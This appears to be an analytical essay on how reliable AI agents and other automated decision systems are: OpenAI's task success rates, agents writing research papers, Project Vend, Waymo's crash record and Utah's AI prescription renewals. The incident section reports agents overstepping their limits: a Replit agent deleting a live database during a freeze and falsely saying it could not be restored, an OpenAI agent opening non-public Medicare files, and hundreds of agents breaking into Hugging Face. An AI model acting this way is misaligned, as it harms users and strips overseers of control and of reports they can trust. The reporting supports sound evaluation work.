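On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work. The table adds figures from the same study reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

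| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 25% |

Agents do worst at code for running a model, which either works or doesn't, and do well at communication, where readers may disagree about what is good. The ranking therefore doesn't follow how much nuance a task requires. The code may be harder. A bug may also show up as a failure while a mediocre progress report passes as a success. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

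According to its September report, OpenAI estimated success rates by having an AI agent examine researchers' sessions and classify the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out can greatly affect the estimate. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 have no clear outcome, excluding the last group gives a success rate of 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the later figures may treat such tasks differently.

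Researchers also decide which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. If agents succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks, and never got better at either, raising the share of monitoring tasks from a quarter to a half would lift their average from 38.5 to 52 percent. OpenAI's September data suggest a similar shift, since technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, were among the uses that grew most between January and August. Changes in task choice could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems.

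People still made most of the decisions about what to research. In September, high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. Researchers working on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

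These are recollections from a few employees, but they concern a kind of decision that benchmarks rarely test. Most of them thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue. One of them had no confidence that this advantage would last.

Researchers have far more agent work to supervise. In October, their agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Nobody can read that much work closely, so researchers have to choose what to check. With agents failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, they could miss many failures.

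### Naam's challenge to the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology investor and author, argues from records like these that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding figures based on benchmarks are roughly six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He derives them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that every five points on the index double METR's 80 percent time horizon.

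A rough check using OpenAI's published success rates agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. If the two-to-four-hour tasks take about 2.8 hours on average and the four-to-eight-hour tasks about 5.7, METR's S-shaped curve drawn through the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because the calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

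Naam's benchmark figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from the index. METR estimated the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Mythos is several months older than the agents OpenAI used in October, so the gap for a newer model would probably be wider. At a 50% success rate, the gap between Mythos and OpenAI's agents is about sevenfold or more. All of these comparisons show a gap, but "more than 30 times" is near the top of the range.

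Some of the gap may come from differences in how human time is measured. METR times generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own specialists, a full tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps to between three- and fourfold. But OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take, so outsiders can't tell how much of the correction applies.

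Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which would otherwise make the agents look worse. This makes the comparison with METR's tasks fairer, because those tasks have clear instructions and known solutions. The allowance is less clearly justified when someone is deciding what to delegate, because a good assistant asks what an ambiguous request means and says when a request is impossible. Agents that don't do this are failing at a part of the job that depends on nuance.

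METR's own work shows that its horizons do not carry over well to other tasks. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because models process images poorly. It also mentioned an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs in which a job's price, a reasonable proxy for the hours it takes, did not predict whether models succeeded. A thirtyfold gap between benchmark tasks and office work would therefore be consistent with what METR had already seen. Such a gap would be evidence against treating the horizon as a measure of all work, but METR does not claim that it is one.

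Forecasters who expect very fast progress have put more weight on METR's study of Anthropic. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario Naam criticises, moved its forecasts earlier in response to the study. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change. He wrote before Naam and was not replying to him, but the two read the evidence from inside the companies differently. Naam does credit the AI Futures Project with warning that times on real work might differ a lot from times on benchmarks.

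If real-world horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, even a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half, which is five doublings at the 3.6-month pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured. Naam's more important claim is that real-world horizons don't grow as fast. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

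The rough calculation above gives some support for this. With OpenAI's March figures, it gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had risen by only three minutes, as one would expect if capability were improving faster than reliability. But if the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 12 percent instead of 13, the 80% horizon for March would be 17 minutes, and its growth would disappear. The published rates are too coarse to show how fast the 80% horizon is growing, but an error of that size would not erase the much larger rise in the 50% horizon.

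### Two research projects and two rejections

A list of delegated tasks leaves out the decisions that connect them, such as when to abandon an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these decisions by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and was asked to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

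The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both papers scored higher on originality than on quality. The agents proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken, but discarded them after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

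The agents were instructed to get reviews from other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Recognising a weak paper was apparently easier for these systems than deciding what to do about it. A company that relies on an agent to notice its own mistakes would therefore also need to check that it acts on them.

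The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But some of the failures don't depend on anyone's preferences. Both papers broke the technical requirements for submission, and the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same problems.

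Blind peer review would have removed the reviewers' bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. In one earlier project, human reviewers scored one of three AI-written papers above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference.

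Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Narayanan, one of the researchers, thinks developers might soon overcome these limitations, but he doubts that this would remove the need for people. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. On that view, even if agents could do every listed task at OpenAI, people would still have to decide what belonged on the list.

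### How much freedom users give their agents

An agent's autonomy depends on how much freedom people give it as well as on how capable it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. Over three months, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical stretch was much shorter. The longest stretches lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the software.

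New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. On the ten-level scale of automation, experienced users were moving from level 5, where a person approves each action, towards level 7, where the computer acts and a person watches.

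This could be better supervision, since people who approve every step soon stop reading the steps, and those who step in only when something looks wrong may be paying more attention. It could also be automation bias, with users intervening only after an obvious mistake. The interruption rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

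Claude Code's use by Anthropic's own staff provides a little more evidence. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They gave it more freedom and got better results, at least on software they knew well and could test.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the longest stretches of work with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, with 50% success, tasks that take people nearly five hours, though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable. If the limit for 80% success on real work is closer to Naam's 16 minutes, users who check on an agent every few minutes aren't holding it back much.

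The same study estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action if every action had the same independent chance of being irreversible. Such actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most jobs would contain none and a few would contain many. Claude classified the actions from limited records and may not have been able to tell, for example, whether a deleted file had a backup.

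### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025, under the name Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had to choose what to stock, set prices and decide when to refuse a customer, and it could search the web, keep notes and message customers.

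Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* describes mispriced goods and a nonexistent payment account. Employees talked Claudius into selling novelty tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. On 1 April it claimed to be a person who could deliver orders while wearing a blazer, and it sent alarmed messages to the building's security staff. In its first report on *Project Vend*, Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, though it saw ways to fix most of the failures.

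Few of these mistakes involved much nuance. A shopkeeper can avoid accidentally selling a cube at a loss by checking what it cost before quoting a price. Deciding how far to indulge a persistent customer takes more judgement, because a little generosity can be good for business. Claudius had customers who enjoyed testing its limits, so the shop was an unusually hard test of resistance to manipulation, although very little was at stake.

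For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and stock, and installed machines in New York and London. It also added two agents to the business, one to act as chief executive and one to make merchandise. According to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

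Anthropic changed the model and the procedures over the same period, so the sales figures can't show how much each contributed. In a chart caption that MarketNews (2026) reproduces, Anthropic says changes to the set-up seem to have stabilised the business and eventually improved it. One of the most useful changes was a requirement to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The chief executive agent helped less, because it too tended to approve generous requests.

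The price check gave Claudius a step to follow in place of a decision it had made badly. To measure the model's contribution, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones. The Decoder reports that the improved shop could still be manipulated and still made legal errors. Nobody had written procedures for these situations.

### What single incidents can prove

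In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from those that run customers' businesses.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure and paused some training.

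A single case proves that a failure is possible. After the Replit incident, nobody could reasonably assume that telling an agent to change nothing would keep a database safe. Sometimes this is all a decision-maker needs to know. A backup that the agent cannot delete costs little and limits the damage however rare the failure is, so a decision-maker can justify one without waiting for a good estimate of the failure rate.

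A single reported failure can't show how often such failures happen, because the rate also depends on how many tasks ended without one. An agent that causes a serious breach once in 100,000 tasks will cause one about every ten days at a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day. If a company that runs 100 tasks a day has breaches equally often, its agent is 100 times as likely to cause one on any given task. News reports almost never include the number of tasks. They also cover dramatic failures with a clear victim more often than quiet ones, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks.

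A growing number of incidents doesn't show that agents are getting less reliable. OpenAI's researchers ran their agents 11 times as much in October as in May. At a constant failure rate per hour of work, they would have had 11 times as many incidents, so the number could have risen even if the agents had become several times safer.

Counting the agents involved can be just as misleading. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. An agent doesn't necessarily have a 58 percent chance of joining such an attack, because these agents were exchanging messages and influencing one another. The attack is therefore closer to one event than to 700 when estimating a rate. The number of agents is more useful for estimating harm, since hundreds of agents can do more damage than one.

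In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Repeated tests can reveal a pattern that a single accident cannot, and OpenAI considered the pattern in these tests serious enough to give up a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, having judged it acceptable, but the release does not show how often the model oversteps its authority.

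To calculate a failure rate from such reports, companies would have to publish the number of tasks their agents ran and every breach, including those that did no harm. They would also need to agree on what counts as a breach. A company that counted only visible damage would record a task as a success even if the agent had opened a file it was not supposed to read.

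## Driverless cars: the longest record of machines making dangerous decisions

Driverless cars come closest to having a complete record of both failures and driving done without failure. American regulators require their operators to report crashes, which can be compared with the number of miles driven. The cars brake, turn and give way without anyone approving the decision first, and a mistake can kill someone. People make the same decisions on the same streets, so the cars' crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers.

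Most driving decisions involve little nuance because competent drivers agree on what to do, for example at a red light. Much of the trouble with driverless cars has come from the exceptions, such as working out what a police officer wants.

### Promises and deadlines

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within about five years. In 2017 the project, by then a sister company called Waymo, was only starting to carry selected volunteers around Phoenix. Its driverless service opened to the public there in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, but in 2021 its partner Argo AI still used safety drivers, and Argo closed in 2022. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than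 a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none until June 2025. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports that Musk then promised to reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but at that point the service without a human driver at the wheel was still limited to Austin, Texas.

Like Simon's forecasts, those for driverless cars were more accurate about what would happen than about when. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week. Progress probably took longer than expected because a car in a demonstration only has to handle one route most of the time, while a taxi with no driver has to handle almost everything it meets. Waymo had wanted to use freeways since 2009 but began carrying passengers on them only in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*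 quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers wrote its latest peer-reviewed safety study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million "rider-only" miles, driven with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

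Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. The counts in the last column are calculated from its published percentages.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3, against 58 |
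| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80, against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183, against 1,024 |

The human figures start from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and they leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate. They don't adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

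These adjustments can't account for the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The adjustment for place is harder to check. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Even if the true human rate in San Francisco were half that, Waymo would still have 80 percent fewer injury crashes there.

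The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate.

Independent analyses mostly support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI both back the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and it too points to fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

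Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Modern safety equipment therefore accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

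Nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, but they would cause one or none by chance 10 to 20 percent of the time. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles, even though its total is close to the 275 million that, by RAND's reasoning, would be needed if there were no deaths. Its simulations of past fatal crashes are encouraging, but they test only the situations that somebody thought to include.

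### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped, so a Waymo car had to recognise the signals and keep waiting even if it seemed to be in the way. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past its buses. In one case, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

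NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how stopping for school buses came into conflict with another sensible behaviour. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. In November Waymo installed a fix that prioritises staying stopped, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

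The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. The software had been right to refer the question to a person. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

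In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief saying that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so the violations were probably a small share of the total.

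Even a small share can be too many when a child could be killed. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the company refused, and asks what evidence should make an operator suspend service. Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise have ridden with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. But pausing for a few hours a day would have given its engineers time to check the fix without testing it around children.

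### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. At a dead traffic light, a driver has to treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm the decision first, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the area.

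Escalation usually works because only a few cases need a person at any one time. Suppose the assistants can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 200. If a power cut raises that to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a car that sends a new request waits an hour for an answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company handles each car separately.

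Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, so reducing them leaves slightly more of the decision to the cars. The thousands of successful crossings are some evidence that this is safe, though a person had confirmed some of them.

### A child, a flood and closed lanes

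On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

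That claim is about reacting, where a computer has an obvious advantage. But a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph, because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's comparison would miss this if it gave the human driver the same starting speed. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time.

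In April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, but still drove into the water. It needed to recognise that the water was too deep to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo responded the same day with tighter weather controls and changes to its maps. These measures make cars less likely to encounter floods, but don't make them better at judging whether a flooded road is safe to cross.

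The freeway failures were more persistent. A driver who sees cones across a lane has to understand that the lane is closed, even if there is room to drive between them. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents of Waymo cars driving onto closed freeways. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might be giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation resembles the school-bus fault, where a reasonable aim also overrode a more important one.

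Waymo stopped using freeways in May, updated its software and returned to them in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic, apparently without recognising what the police were doing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway trips in other states. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The company had already updated how its cars respond to officers directing traffic, after a collision in which something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

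### Waymo's route and Tesla's

Waymo removes the driver first, then expands where its cars operate. The cars drive themselves only within a fixed area and under permitted conditions, and remote assistants respond to their requests for guidance but do not steer. Waymo has added cities one at a time, and its safety data include no appreciable driving in snow. California allowed it onto some freeways in March 2024, but The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the company had "no immediate plans" to use them. Its freeway service began about 20 months after it received permission.

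Tesla started with driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. A human driver has to supervise the software, and Tesla is trying to improve it until it needs no supervision. Waymo calls this route a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Tesla's early robotaxi record is poor. Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, about one every 55,000 miles, even though each car carried a safety monitor. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, adjusted for unreported crashes. Nine crashes is a small sample, but even the favourable end of the 95 percent interval is about one crash every 120,000 miles. The comparison is still unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi operators have to report minor scrapes that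 human drivers may never mention. Comparing injury crashes would be fairer, but Jacobs mentions only one minor injury, too few to calculate a rate.

Remote help also works differently at Tesla, whose remote operators can drive the car themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while they were driving, including one in which the operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from newer data that Tesla's crashes are growing faster than its mileage. The author, a critic of the company, notes that more of the supervised driving now takes place in cities, which could raise the crash rate even if the software hasn't got worse.

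None of this shows that cameras are inadequate or that Tesla's approach can't work. Waymo has been working on driverless cars far longer, so its first half-million driverless miles would be a better comparison than its latest 271 million.

### Does a good record carry over?

Waymo's safety record has carried over well from one city to the next. In Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven least, its injury crash rates are 84 and 87 percent below those of human drivers. Across the whole service, the rate was 80 percent below the human rate at 7.1 million miles and 82 percent below at 271.3 million. This is the best evidence so far for the reliability claim when people delegate a decision with lives at stake, and it supports those who expect success to extend to similar cases.

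It extended much less well to new kinds of situations. More than 100 million miles of driving, nearly all on surface streets, did not reveal that the cars would drive between cones into a closed freeway lane. Crash statistics would not have exposed the problem afterwards either, because Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes or the school-bus fault. Investigators learned of these failures from bus cameras, police and bystanders.

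Updates also need testing, even when the territory stays the same. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault on streets where Waymo was already operating. At Waymo's more recent pace of over four million miles a week, its cars would have a serious-injury crash about once every five months. The faulty release was in use for about 11 weeks before Waymo began replacing it, so a release could double the rate of serious crashes and be replaced without anyone noticing the increase in the crash data.

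Driving is also easier to correct than many nuanced decisions. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop, although stopping was little help in the power cut. In the Stanford medical cases, by contrast, doing nothing would have been a severe error more than a third of the time. Waymo's engineers also knew what their fix had to achieve, because everyone agreed that a car should wait for a school bus. They would have no such target for a decision on which competent people disagree.

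California's DMV has barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways but still lets them carry passengers on surface streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will reconsider the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

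## Prescription renewals and Medicare approvals decided with AI

California's regulators widen or narrow what Waymo's cars may do as evidence comes in, and Utah is trying a similar approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The same month Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, began using AI in six states to help decide which treatments it would pay for. The mistake most likely to hurt a patient is wrongly renewing a prescription in Utah's programme and wrongly refusing to pay for a treatment in Medicare's.

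### A renewal request in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name, drug and dose against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

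Next, the software interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It has to escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, look complex or contain conflicting information. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

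The pilot initially covered 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose, which removes much of the nuance from the decision. A doctor who thinks a patient's blood pressure is a little low might try a smaller dose, but the software can only renew the existing prescription or escalate the case.

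The agreement relaxes human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. On the ten-level scale of automation, this moves renewals from level 5 to level 7 and beyond, so they become delegated decisions only in the second phase.

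The pilot had not reached that point after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a doctor approving every renewal.

### Where 91 and 97 percent come from

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, citing the state's data sheet, that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. Otherwise, that doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the request. The 97 percent figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least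 one doctor found appropriate. The table shows these results per 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information, but the second would renew | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| Escalated | The doctor agreed with escalating | 193 |
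| Escalated | The doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the objections. A second doctor reviewing the approvals would probably have raised some new objections. If second doctors were as strict as first ones, they would have objected to about 43 of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. Both doctors would then have approved 85 percent of the recommended renewals, and they would have agreed with each other on 88 percent, counting shared objections. That is close to the 91 percent agreement between the software and the first doctor, which fits the claim in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

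The software also seems to have escalated the right sort of case. Doctors were willing to renew 91 percent of the requests it recommended renewing, but apparently only about 31 percent of those it escalated. Most agents in the Princeton tests were much worse at telling good decisions from doubtful ones. However, if the doctors saw the software's recommendation before forming a view, automation bias could have made them agree with it more often in both groups.

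The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. With 250 requests, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 91 percent figure would be about 86 to 94 percent. The state has since commissioned an independent review. Before launch, Doctronic had reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care consultations, but that figure poorly predicted how often doctors would accept its renewals.

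Agreement also does not show whether patients were harmed. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the software disagreed, the risk ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". But a doctor was approving every renewal at that stage, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the software would be without that approval.

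### The licensing board's objection

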